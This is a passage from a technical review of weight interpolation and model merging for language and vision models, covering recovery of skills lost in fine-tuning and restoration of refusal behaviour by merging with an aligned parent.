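The soups performed nearly as well as averaging the outputs of all 72 models, while using only the compute needed to run one. For a much larger model, already near the best accuracy achieved on ImageNet, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 versions reached 90.94%, compared with 90.72% for the version with the best held-out accuracy. Gains on four text-classification tasks were smaller and sometimes zero. Soups also did not improve the accuracy of the model's confidence estimates as much as averaging outputs did.

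A soup moves back toward the parent only where the siblings differ. If two updates have equal length and cosine similarity c (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), their average is √((1 + c)/2) times as long as either. The average is 71% as long for two updates at right angles, and 45% as long for five updates of equal length that are all at right angles to one another. Such a soup is closer to the parent than its ingredients are, but it is not on the line between the parent and any one of them.

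Including the parent in a soup moves the averaged weights toward the parent. A soup of four derivatives and the parent keeps four fifths of the derivatives' average update. A soup of one derivative and the parent is the same as WiSE-FT at α = 0.5.

The soups may also have recovered little lost accuracy. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parent model of these CLIP derivatives scored 75.4% on ImageNet and 46.2% on the shifted sets. The best single derivative already scored slightly higher than the parent on the shifted sets, so the soups were adding to its accuracy rather than restoring a loss. Some of the other derivatives had fallen far below the parent on these sets, to as little as 36.7%.

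### A soup from one model

Most people who download a fine-tuned model get only one version of it, so they have no others to average it with. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' method, MonoSoup, tries to make up for this using only that version's update. Like Abro and Tahir's spectral filter, it uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's update into patterns of different strength, but it keeps a share of the weak patterns, which the filter deletes.

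To decide how many patterns count as strong, MonoSoup uses the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is a pattern's share of the total strength. Four equal patterns have an effective rank of 4, and if one pattern dominates, the value is close to 1. The method then multiplies the two parts of the update by

λ_weak = ρ + (1 − ρ)c
λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak

In this formula, c is the size of the weak part relative to the whole update, and ρ is the square of the ratio between the strongest weak pattern and the strongest pattern overall. If c is 0.3 and ρ is 0.05, MonoSoup keeps about a third of the weak part and two thirds of the strong part. The two shares always add to 1. If both were 0.5 in every layer, this would be ordinary interpolation at α = 0.5. MonoSoup therefore moves the weights back toward the parent, with a separate α for the strong and the weak patterns of each layer.

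Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested the method on 70 of the CLIP derivatives from the soup experiments and give detailed figures for four of them. One version sets the boundary by effective rank, while the other puts 80% of the update's squared strength in the strong part. Each cell shows accuracy on ImageNet, then on the shifted sets.

| Derivative | Unrepaired | WiSE-FT, best α | MonoSoup, effective rank | MonoSoup, 80% |
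|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on shifted sets | 78.1 / 50.7 | 78.1 / 51.5 | 78.2 / 50.9 | 78.3 / 51.6 |
| Worst on shifted sets | 76.5 / 36.7 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.0 / 42.8 | 78.6 / 44.2 |
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 80.3 / 48.9 | 80.0 / 50.0 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6 | 78.0 / 45.8 | 77.4 / 45.2 | 77.8 / 46.5 |

The damaged models gained the most under every method. MonoSoup's advantage over plain interpolation is modest. Its effective-rank version, which needs no tuning, did slightly worse than WiSE-FT on the shifted sets in all four cases and better on ImageNet in three. The researchers chose WiSE-FT's α to maximise accuracy on the shifted sets, so the comparison favours WiSE-FT there and understates what it could do on ImageNet. Combining the two methods also helped. Averaged over the 70 models, interpolating between the parent and a MonoSoup-edited derivative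 gave a better trade-off than interpolating between the parent and the original derivative.

Abro and Tahir's filter is based on the assumption that the weak patterns in an update are mostly residue from noisy training. But when Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues deleted these patterns from the ImageNet derivatives, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even when the remaining patterns held 95% of the squared strength. On 20 smaller image tasks, keeping only 5% of the patterns barely reduced accuracy. Whether the weak patterns can be discarded evidently depends on the task, and ImageNet is much broader than recognising handwritten digits or makes of car.

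The researchers also tried MonoSoup on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Fine-tuning on mathematics in English had lowered its average accuracy on mathematics problems in eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. They tested only one fine-tuned model with one sampling seed, so the rise above the parent may not mean much.

### Which siblings average well

The two papers on soups seem to disagree about when averaging helps. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues found larger gains when the angle between the two updates was closer to 90 degrees. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of their 70 models and concluded that merging works when the updates point in similar directions.

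Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a gain. The 2022 baseline was the mean accuracy of the two models, while the 2026 baseline was the accuracy of the better one. If two models score 80% and 70% and a model with their averaged weights scores 78%, merging gains 3 points by the first definition and loses 2 by the second.

The merging methods also differed. Wortsman and colleagues took a plain average, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used Model Stock, which multiplies the average update in each layer by 2c/(1 + c), where c is again the cosine similarity. This keeps two thirds of the average update at c = 0.5 and none at c = 0, which returns the parent. When c is near 0, the merged model is nearly the parent and is very unlikely to beat a good derivative on ImageNet, so the method itself produces some of the link between similarity and success.

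One experiment avoids this problem. It used a soup made by plain averaging, starting from the best ImageNet model and adding any model whose update was similar enough to those already in the soup. This soup did about as well as a greedy soup, whose models are chosen by held-out accuracy. But a rule that only excluded a few badly mismatched models might do equally well, so the result does not show that more similarity is always better.

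Such mismatches do occur. One pair of fine-tuned models scored 76.2% and 76.5% on ImageNet, but merging them with Model Stock produced a model that scored 13.2%. Another pair scored 78.7% and 80.3%, and their merged model scored 30.4%. Both papers could be right if siblings must be similar enough for the weights between them to work, but siblings that meet this condition merge better when they make different mistakes.

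### Birds outside the training set

The shifted ImageNet sets contain unfamiliar pictures of familiar categories. A bird experiment in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, from October 2026, tested categories absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model to name 200 kinds of bird, then tested it on 348 other bird classes that the parent could already name fairly well.

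| α | Trained birds | Other birds | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 88.8 | 82.9 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 | 106% |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 94% |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 57% |
| 1 (derivative) | 91.1 | 71.6 | 0% |

The repair was easy in this case because the parent already scored 88.8% on the birds used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had added only 2.2 points, so there was little gain for interpolation to undo.

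A second test in the same experiment gave a different pattern. The model had to match pictures to descriptions of a bird's features that didn't include its name. On the untrained birds, the parent scored 13.9%, the derivative 13.7%, and the halfway model 15.1%. Comparing only the parent and derivative would suggest that fine-tuning had changed almost nothing and, as with the sketches, would miss the improvement between them.

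These figures come from one model, one training run and five values of α. A derivative trained on feature descriptions as well as names behaved similarly, scoring 76.0% on the names of the other birds and 82.0% at the halfway point. This is somewhat reassuring, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much the curve would vary, and five values are too few to locate the best α.

### SAM-CLIP, where no α worked

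In *SAM-CLIP*, Wang, Vasu and colleagues (2023) wanted a single model that could outline and name objects. They started from SAM (the Segment Anything Model), which outlines the object a user points to but doesn't identify it. As a baseline, they trained SAM for 20 epochs (passes through the data) to reproduce CLIP's output for each image, without also training it to outline objects. The resulting model learned to classify images but lost much of its ability to outline objects.

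Interpolation could not repair this. No value of α gave both more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet and a score above 35 on COCO, an outlining test on which SAM itself scores 41.2. The interpolated models were poor at naming objects when their weights were close to SAM's, and poor at outlining them when close to the derivative's.

When Wang and colleagues trained on CLIP's outputs and a sample of SAM's segmentation data together, the resulting model reached about 72% on ImageNet and 40.9 on COCO. This shows that the network could learn both skills, even though no weights on the line between this parent and this derivative performed well at both.

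This case differs from the successes in several ways. Before fine-tuning, CLIP could already classify 76.6% of ImageNet correctly, while SAM could not classify images at all. But moving the weights back can still help when the parent model is weak. On pictures from wildlife cameras, CLIP scored 15.1 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 52.1 after, and the model halfway between the two scored 55.8.

The output layers are a more likely cause. SAM has no part that produces CLIP-style output, so Wang and colleagues added three new layers for this. As the rest of the network moves back toward SAM, those layers receive features unlike the derivative's features they were trained on. In WiSE-FT, the parent and derivative both score the same list of categories, and mixing their weights roughly mixes those scores, whereas SAM has no such scores to mix.

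The two skills may also need different features. Wang and colleagues point out that SAM's training favours fine detail, which helps locate edges, while CLIP's favours the overall content of an image. In the ImageNet and bird experiments, by contrast, both the old skill and the new one involved matching pictures to words.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is uncertain which matters most. A fine-tuned language model usually keeps its parent's vocabulary and output layer, and the parent can usually make some attempt at the new task. In those respects, a fine-tuned language model is more like CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet than like SAM trained to imitate CLIP.

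## Experiments on language models: recovering lost skills

Interpolating a language model's weights with its parent's can restore some of the skill it lost in preference training, a loss known as the alignment tax. The parent is the less aligned model in this case, so interpolation also makes the model somewhat less aligned.

### The alignment tax

In 2023, Lin and colleagues measured the skills that OpenLLaMA-3B lost during preference training. They first trained the model to follow instructions, which gave them the parent, and then trained it on human preferences for ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these picks. The reward rose over the rounds, but reading comprehension and French-to-English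 translation kept getting worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

They then interpolated between the weights from before and after preference training, and compared this with other remedies. These included stopping training early, penalising the weights for moving away from the parent, using LoRA, and training the model to imitate the parent's outputs. Every remedy reduced the tax but also lost some of the reward. Interpolation had a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

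Replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining text into the new training, takes more computation than interpolation. Most developers can't use it because they don't have the parent's pretraining data, but OpenLLaMA's is public. Even with four times as much replayed text as preference data, replay beat interpolation only on reading comprehension, and did worse on common sense and translation. The replayed text was about 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a thousandth of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data, so the model probably got very little practice at many skills.

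Averaging only the early layers had improved both the reward and the older skills, which suggested giving each part of the network its own α. Lin and colleagues call this heterogeneous model averaging, or HMA. It divides the layers into three blocks and fixes the mean of their coefficients:

(α₁ + α₂ + α₃)/3 = α

If the mean is 0.2, for example, the three blocks might get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To choose the values, the researchers collected high-reward answers from the derivative and looked for the mixture most likely to produce them. HMA is therefore meant to keep as much alignment as possible for a given average distance from the parent.

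HMA needs no data on the old skills, which is useful because a language model has too many skills to test them all. When the researchers instead tuned each layer's coefficient on reading comprehension, the mixture did poorly on common sense. Dividing the network more finely, into six or nine blocks, raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra coefficients overfitted the reward.

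The researchers also applied HMA to two larger models, with a mean α of 0.2. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 judged the model's answer better than one by GPT-4.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
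| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All the scores rose, mostly by small amounts. The comparison leaves out the parent models' scores, so it doesn't show what share of the loss was recovered. The gain of 1.5 points on reading, for example, could be most of the loss or a small part of it.

The higher win rates are surprising, since averaging had generally reduced reward somewhat. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 to reduce the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Under their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the preference update, which would leave just 36% of the gain according to the quadratic account. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, so 0.2 is probably better as a starting point for a search than as a rule.

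The win rate is also a poor measure of safety. GPT-4 judged answers to ordinary requests, and a model can improve on those while refusing fewer harmful ones. Gemma's safety score on ToxiGen, for instance, dropped much sooner than its instruction-following did, so anyone who uses interpolation to reduce the alignment tax should test refusal separately.

### Success over many attempts

Fine-tuning can also damage an ability that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. If a developer can check answers cheaply, for instance by running a program against a set of tests, the model can make many attempts and only one has to be right. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

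Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average Pass@1 is 50%, and its Pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. After more training, it always solves the first problem but solves the second only one time in ten. Pass@1 rises to 55%, but Pass@4 falls to 67% because the model has only a 34% chance of solving the second problem in four attempts.

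Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, each on 30,000 mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early and then declined. They also sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and found that the answers and arithmetic steps became less varied as training continued. The models were settling on one line of reasoning per problem, so their extra attempts mostly repeated the first.

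They express the trade-off as an upper limit:

average Pass@k ≤ 1 − (b² + v)^(k/2)

Here b is the average error rate on a single attempt, called the bias, and v is the variance of p across problems. More training reduced b but increased v, as the model began solving some problems almost always and others almost never. In the example above, b falls from 0.5 to 0.45 while v rises from 0 to about 0.2, and the limit on Pass@4 drops from 94% to 84%.

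To repair this, Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of a late checkpoint (a copy saved during training) with those of an early one. For a range of mixtures, the averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early checkpoint. An equal mixture worked reasonably well on all their datasets. With this mixture, both measures kept improving as the late checkpoint got more training, so the developer no longer had to stop early to protect Pass@k.

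The early checkpoint was not the parent, because it had already had one epoch of fine-tuning. If Δ_early and Δ_late are the two checkpoints' updates, the equal mixture is

θ = θ_parent + Δ_early + ½(Δ_late − Δ_early)

so it keeps everything from the first epoch and half of the change since then. An equal mixture with the parent would keep only half of the first epoch as well. The ability that came back was also one that had peaked during fine-tuning, and the parent may never have had it to the same degree. This makes the result weaker evidence about forgetting, in the sense of losing what the parent could do, than its resemblance to WiSE-FT suggests.

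Sampling more randomly is a simpler way to get varied answers, but it didn't work as well as mixing the weights. It reduced the variance but raised the average error rate, while mixing reduced both. When the researchers chose among many answers by majority vote or with a reward model, the mixed Gemma also did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint on a set of 500 competition problems.

Variety also matters for later training. Dang and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own correct answers, and reached higher accuracy with less data when they started from the mixture than from either checkpoint. They also prove that, in a simplified case where several strategies are equally good, ordinary reinforcement learning ends up using only one of them. A penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this, but it keeps the good strategies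 in their original proportions. At least in this simplified case, reinforcement learning can't bring back variety that earlier fine-tuning removed.

The effect was weaker in a larger model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on general reasoning data and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Pass@k never fell, though its growth slowed. Mixing the last checkpoint with the one from the third epoch still improved both measures, but 30 problems are too few to measure the gain precisely.

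### Planted numbers

Interpolation also removes things the model learned during fine-tuning. Pandey (2026), in *Cheap Forgetting*, planted a hundred 16-digit numbers in training texts and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the texts with LoRA. The fine-tuned model reproduced 97% of the numbers. After interpolation halfway back to the parent (α = 0.5), it reproduced none.

Removing memorized numbers is welcome if they are, say, customers' bank details that got into the training data by accident. But interpolation shrinks the whole update, so it could just as easily remove a part number that a company wanted its model to know. Exact strings are probably among the first things the model loses, because one wrong digit makes the whole string wrong.

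A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose the derivative gives each correct digit a probability of 99.8%, enough to reproduce a whole number 97% of the time, and the parent gives all ten digits equal probability. If the scores for the digits mix in proportion to α, as the first-order approximation implies, the halfway model would give each correct digit a probability of about 88%. It would then get all 16 digits right about 13% of the time if it sampled them, and every time if it always chose the most likely digit. The measured rate was zero, so the memorised numbers seem to have faded faster than the approximation predicts.

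Pandey also measured the loss on text the model had not trained on. It was 2.39 for the derivative and 2.20 at α = 0.5, and the latter is about the same as the parent's loss. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at predicting such text, so by this measure interpolation had no gain to preserve. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much useful new knowledge would survive a repair that removes the memorised numbers.

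Stopping training early was much less effective at removing the numbers. When Pandey matched the two methods at a loss of about 2.25, the early-stopped model reproduced 71% of the numbers and the interpolated model 7%. These results come from one small model and one kind of string. Pandey doesn't claim a formal privacy guarantee, and a string that the model no longer produces in one test might still appear in another.

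### Preventing the loss during training

A developer who controls the training can also try to prevent the damage, and in some experiments this worked better than repairing it afterwards.

FLOW, a method by Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, changes how much each training example counts. It first runs the parent on every example and records the loss, ℓ. During fine-tuning, each example then gets the weight

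w = exp(−ℓ/m)

where m is the median loss. An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, one at the median gets 0.37, and one with twice the median loss gets 0.14. The parent already does fairly well on the easy examples, so they should pull its weights less far than the hard ones would. The method needs the parent but none of the parent's training data.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 mathematics examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.5% to 63.4% but cut its score on short programming tasks from 28.4% to 16.8%. Llama's programming score fell from 38.0% to 17.8%. The table, calculated from their scores, shows the share of the mathematics gain each method kept and the share of the programming loss it undid or avoided.

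| Method | Gemma: gain kept | Gemma: loss undone | Llama: gain kept | Llama: loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 74% | 76% | 76% | 83% |
| LoRA | 92% | 78% | 92% | 80% |
| Penalty for leaving the parent | 99% | 69% | 100% | 78% |
| FLOW | 98% | 86% | 97% | 90% |

The quadratic account predicts that interpolation at α = 0.5 will keep 75% of the gain and undo 75% of the damage, and Gemma's results are within about a percentage point of both figures. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the account describes losses and these results are pass/fail scores. The account fits less well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the halfway Gemma model slightly outperformed the parent.

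FLOW was better than interpolation on both measures in the table, for both models. Sanyal and colleagues tested interpolation only at α = 0.5, and a higher α would have kept more of the gain in mathematics, but the choice of α probably can't explain the whole difference. If the quadratic account holds, a mixture that keeps 98% of the gain would undo only about 26% of the damage, far less than FLOW's 86% for Gemma. On MMLU, however, interpolation did better than FLOW for both models, scoring 53.3% against 51.9% for Llama.

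Combining FLOW with interpolation was not always better than using one method alone. On image classifiers, interpolating a FLOW-trained model with its parent gave a better average of old and new accuracy than interpolating an ordinary derivative, but FLOW without interpolation did better still. For ResNet-50, the average was 76.0% for the combination and 81.2% for FLOW alone. The FLOW-trained model had lost only about 3 points on its old task, so interpolation could recover little accuracy there, and it removed a good deal of the new skill.

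In *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevent damage by restricting how each neuron's weights can change. Their method relies on the ReLU, which outputs zero unless a neuron's weighted input is above zero. In OPT-1.3B, an older language model that uses ReLUs, a neuron outputs zero on 96% of tokens on average. A small change to the neuron's weights usually leaves its output on those tokens at zero, so only the tokens that activate the neuron need protection.

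The method works as follows:

1. Run the parent on 2,048 tokens of ordinary text and record which tokens activate each neuron.
2. For each neuron, choose a limited number of these tokens to protect.
3. After every training step, remove the part of the neuron's weight change that would alter its response to the protected tokens.

Suppose a neuron has two weights and its one protected token has the input (1, 0). A change of (0.3, 0.5) would alter the neuron's response by 0.3, so the method reduces the change to (0, 0.5). The neuron responds to the protected token exactly as before and can still learn from other inputs. (In a full network, the earlier layers are changing as well, so the protection is only approximate.)

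An older method, Adam-NSCL, blocks the same directions of change for every neuron in a layer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own method on OPT-1.3B, blocking the same number of directions per neuron in both. Their method caused less forgetting at all six settings, by a factor of 1.1 at the loosest and 4.3 at the strictest. With a looser limit on the number of protected tokens, it prevented about 96% of the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

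The advantage was smaller by other measures. On OPT-6.7B, both methods prevented about 85% of the forgetting, though the model learned slightly more with the new one. On OPT-1.3B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy across five tasks by 2.9 points, while the new method at one setting lowered it by 1.0. But when the old and new methods blocked the same number of directions, their accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points. The fine-tuning also lasted only 128 steps, and many newer language models don't use plain ReLUs.

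Interpolation did add something to prevention here. Zhang and colleagues moved each finished model back toward the parent until its loss on old text was no higher than the parent's, then compared how much of the new text each had learned. The models trained with either form of protection had learned 0.027 to 0.043 nats more than the ordinary derivative. Protecting old behaviour during training evidently let them keep more of their update.

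### Merges in practice

Developers have used related merges in building complete models, but only some of these merges move a model back toward its parent.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a language model with three billion weights that can read texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its developers trained it first on general text, then on long texts, then on reasoning, and finally on instructions and preferences. After the last stage, the model did better on mathematics, science and coding but worse on RULER, a test of how well a model handles long texts. The developers traced the loss to the reasoning stage. They had also limited the preference data to 24,000 tokens per example, so it included none of the longest texts.

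Hugging Face restored the model's long-text performance with two merges. It first averaged the checkpoints from preference training into a "soup". It then averaged the soup with a mid-training checkpoint that handled long texts well, weighting the soup 0.9 and the checkpoint 0.1. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face released it as SmolLM3.

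Whether this was a return to an ancestor depends on which checkpoint they used, and they don't identify it. If the soup descended directly from that checkpoint, the merge was interpolation at α = 0.9 across several stages of training. If the checkpoint had been trained further on its own, the merge also added the effects of training that the soup's ancestors never had. The size of the recovery is a weak clue to which case applies. Under the quadratic account, merging at α = 0.9 would undo only 19% of the damage, yet the long-text score returned to the base model's level. Perhaps the soup had already repaired part of the loss, or the extra checkpoint was unusually good at long texts.

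Developers can also move the weights back between rounds of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies preference training that runs in several rounds, each with a new reward model, and gives a formula for where each round should start:

start of next round = (1 − η) × start of this round + η × end of this round

This is interpolation with the parent, with η corresponding to α. If η is 0.5 and each round moves a weight by 1, the first round takes it from 0 to 1 and the second starts at 0.5 and ends at 1.5. The model still makes progress, but it keeps only half of each round's change. Starting from the full result of the previous round is risky because the model's answers may have become too uniform for further training to improve them, as in the experiments of Dang and colleagues, and any bad habits from that round may be hard to unlearn.

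This step is part of WARP, a method that Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. WARP trains several models from the same starting point, merges them, and moves the merged weights part of the way back before the next round. The last step does move weights back toward the parent, but they are the weights of a merged model, and more training usually follows. Google reported using an improved version of WARP, along with other methods, to train Gemma 3. The developers evidently found the full procedure useful, but we can't tell from this how much the move back contributed.

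The clinical model GatorTronLlama is a different case. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, made it by training the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B further on medical literature and hospital notes. It was poor at following instructions, so they merged it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that Meta had trained for that purpose. Neither of these models is the other's parent, since both descend from the same pretrained model. If s is the share of Instruct in a linear merge, the result is

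θ = θ_pretrained + (1 − s)Δ_clinical + sΔ_instruct

so the merge shrinks the clinical update and adds part of another one. The instruction-following came from Instruct. The title calls the problem forgetting, but the pretrained model had never had that instruction training, so GatorTronLlama had not lost it.

Lyu and colleagues tried both straight-line and spherical merges. The table gives results for the spherical ones, as percentages.

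| Model | Medical tests | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 68.96 | 22.44 |
| Merge with 40% Instruct | 70.39 | not given |
| Merge with 70% Instruct | 69.69 | 51.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.45 | 52.53 |

The merge with 70% Instruct closed 97% of the gap in instruction-following and still scored higher on the medical tests than either original model. But even after its clinical training, GatorTronLlama scored only half a point higher on those tests than Instruct, a general model, so they can't show much about how well a merge keeps clinical knowledge.

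Clinical writing tasks give some further evidence. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the merged and unmerged models on five such tasks, including summarising hospital stays and listing a patient's active problems, and scored the results by similarity to reference texts. The spherical merge with 40% Instruct scored highest on all five. On X-ray reports, it did as well after 64 training examples as GatorTronLlama did after 256. Producing nine candidate merged models took 40 minutes, whereas training GatorTronLlama on medical instructions took more than 18 hours on the same hardware.

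The straight-line merge was less successful. After fine-tuning, it scored below GatorTronLlama on two of the five tasks and tied with it on a third. The straight-line merge contained 50% Instruct and the spherical merge contained 40%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the path from the effect of the proportions.

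## Experiments on safety: merging with the aligned parent

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals. Hsu, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Safe LoRA* (2024), using Llama-2-7B-Chat and about 50,000 ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that the model answered without any refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87%. Many of these answers were not very harmful, though. GPT-4 gave them an average rating of 2.25 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

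The size of the loss is hard to predict. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four aligned models on harmless data from up to five domains, giving 16 combinations of model and domain. Refusal fell in 15 of them. Training on mathematics lowered refusal by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by between 26 and 44. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

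### Three models and four tasks

Farn and colleagues tested the simplest repair, interpolation with the aligned parent. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on reasoning, medical advice, code and software tool use, with three random seeds each. They then built mixtures from α = 0.1 to 0.9 and, without using any safety data, kept the one that scored best on held-out examples of the new task.

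The safety tests sent the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI. WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful answers, classified the responses. Each cell in the table gives results for the parent, the derivative and the merged model, in that order. Task scores are accuracy for reasoning and code, and similarity to reference answers, out of 100, for medicine and tools. The other columns give attack success rates in percent.

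| Model and task | Task score | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 12.4 / 6.4 |
| LLaMA, medicine | 52.4 / 57.1 / 57.4 | 0.0 / 30.1 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 38.9 / 4.1 |
| LLaMA, code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 0.0 / 2.3 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 11.7 / 4.3 |
| LLaMA, tools | 89.8 / 89.9 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 3.5 / 2.4 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 29.0 / 39.2 / 40.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
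| Gemma, medicine | 51.5 / 52.5 / 52.4 | 0.6 / 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 1.9 / 1.2 |
| Gemma, code | 52.0 / 52.6 / 53.0 | 0.6 / 2.8 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 5.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemma, tools | 72.8 / 88.0 / 87.9 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 0.4 / 2.4 / 1.0 | 9.1 / 17.9 / 12.3 |
| Qwen, medicine | 52.7 / 57.5 / 57.2 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.5 | 9.1 / 12.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen, code | 85.9 / 88.1 / 89.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 9.1 / 8.0 / 7.9 |
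| Qwen, tools | 93.6 / 93.7 / 94.9 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 9.1 / 8.1 / 9.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and merging then lowered it in 21. Merging also improved the task score in nine of the twelve cases and lowered it by at most 0.3 points in the others. But fine-tuning often reduced safety only slightly. On AdvBench, only the LLaMA model trained on medical conversations fulfilled more than 5% of the requests, so most of the evidence that merging can greatly improve safety comes from LLaMA and from HEx-PHI.

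In the most striking case, the medical LLaMA, merging restored 92% of the safety it had lost, as measured by HEx-PHI, and slightly raised its task score. Under the quadratic account, a mixture that undoes 92% of the damage keeps only about half of the task gain. Thresholds could explain part of the difference, but not why the task score rose. Perhaps the derivative had overfitted its 9,000 training conversations, and merging reversed some of the overfitting.

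Choosing α by task score alone can leave most of the safety loss in place, so a developer who does this still has to test refusal. Farn and colleagues applied the same rule to two other ways of merging with the parent, spherical interpolation and DARE, which randomly deletes part of the update and scales up the rest. On the medical LLaMA, these methods had slightly higher task scores than the plain average, but they left the HEx-PHI rate at about 24%, compared with 4% for the average. This may be only because the rule picked mixtures closer to the derivative.

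Dropout and weight decay, two common ways to limit overfitting during training, did not substitute for merging. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, and weight decay keeps pulling the trained weights toward zero. For LLaMA trained on reasoning, dropout raised the HEx-PHI rate from 12% to 36%, and weight decay raised it to 31%.

The LLaMA parent model gave harmful answers in only three of HEx-PHI's eleven categories: malware, political campaigning and privacy violations. After training on reasoning or medicine, the model gave harmful answers in all eleven, with some of the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Merging improved safety in most categories, but not in a few.

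Farn and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Fine-tuning damaged refusal more in the smaller Qwen models but more in the larger Gemma model, so size alone doesn't predict the loss. Merging reduced the average attack success rate at every size.

Merging also restored most of the instruction-following that LLaMA had lost on IFEval. The reasoning and medical derivatives had lost the most on this test, and had also lost the most refusal behavior. This is consistent with a common cause, but it would also happen if those two datasets changed the model more than the others, for instance by teaching it a new style of answer.

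### SafeLoRA

If only a few layers are responsible for the lost refusals, plain interpolation removes useful learning from all the others for no benefit. Hsu and colleagues' SafeLoRA tries to find the responsible layers from the weights alone. It assumes that alignment training changed the weights in recognisable directions, which is contested.

For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned parent: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The unaligned model is usually the published pretrained version.
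2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Multiply the layer's update ΔW by C, and measure the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW.

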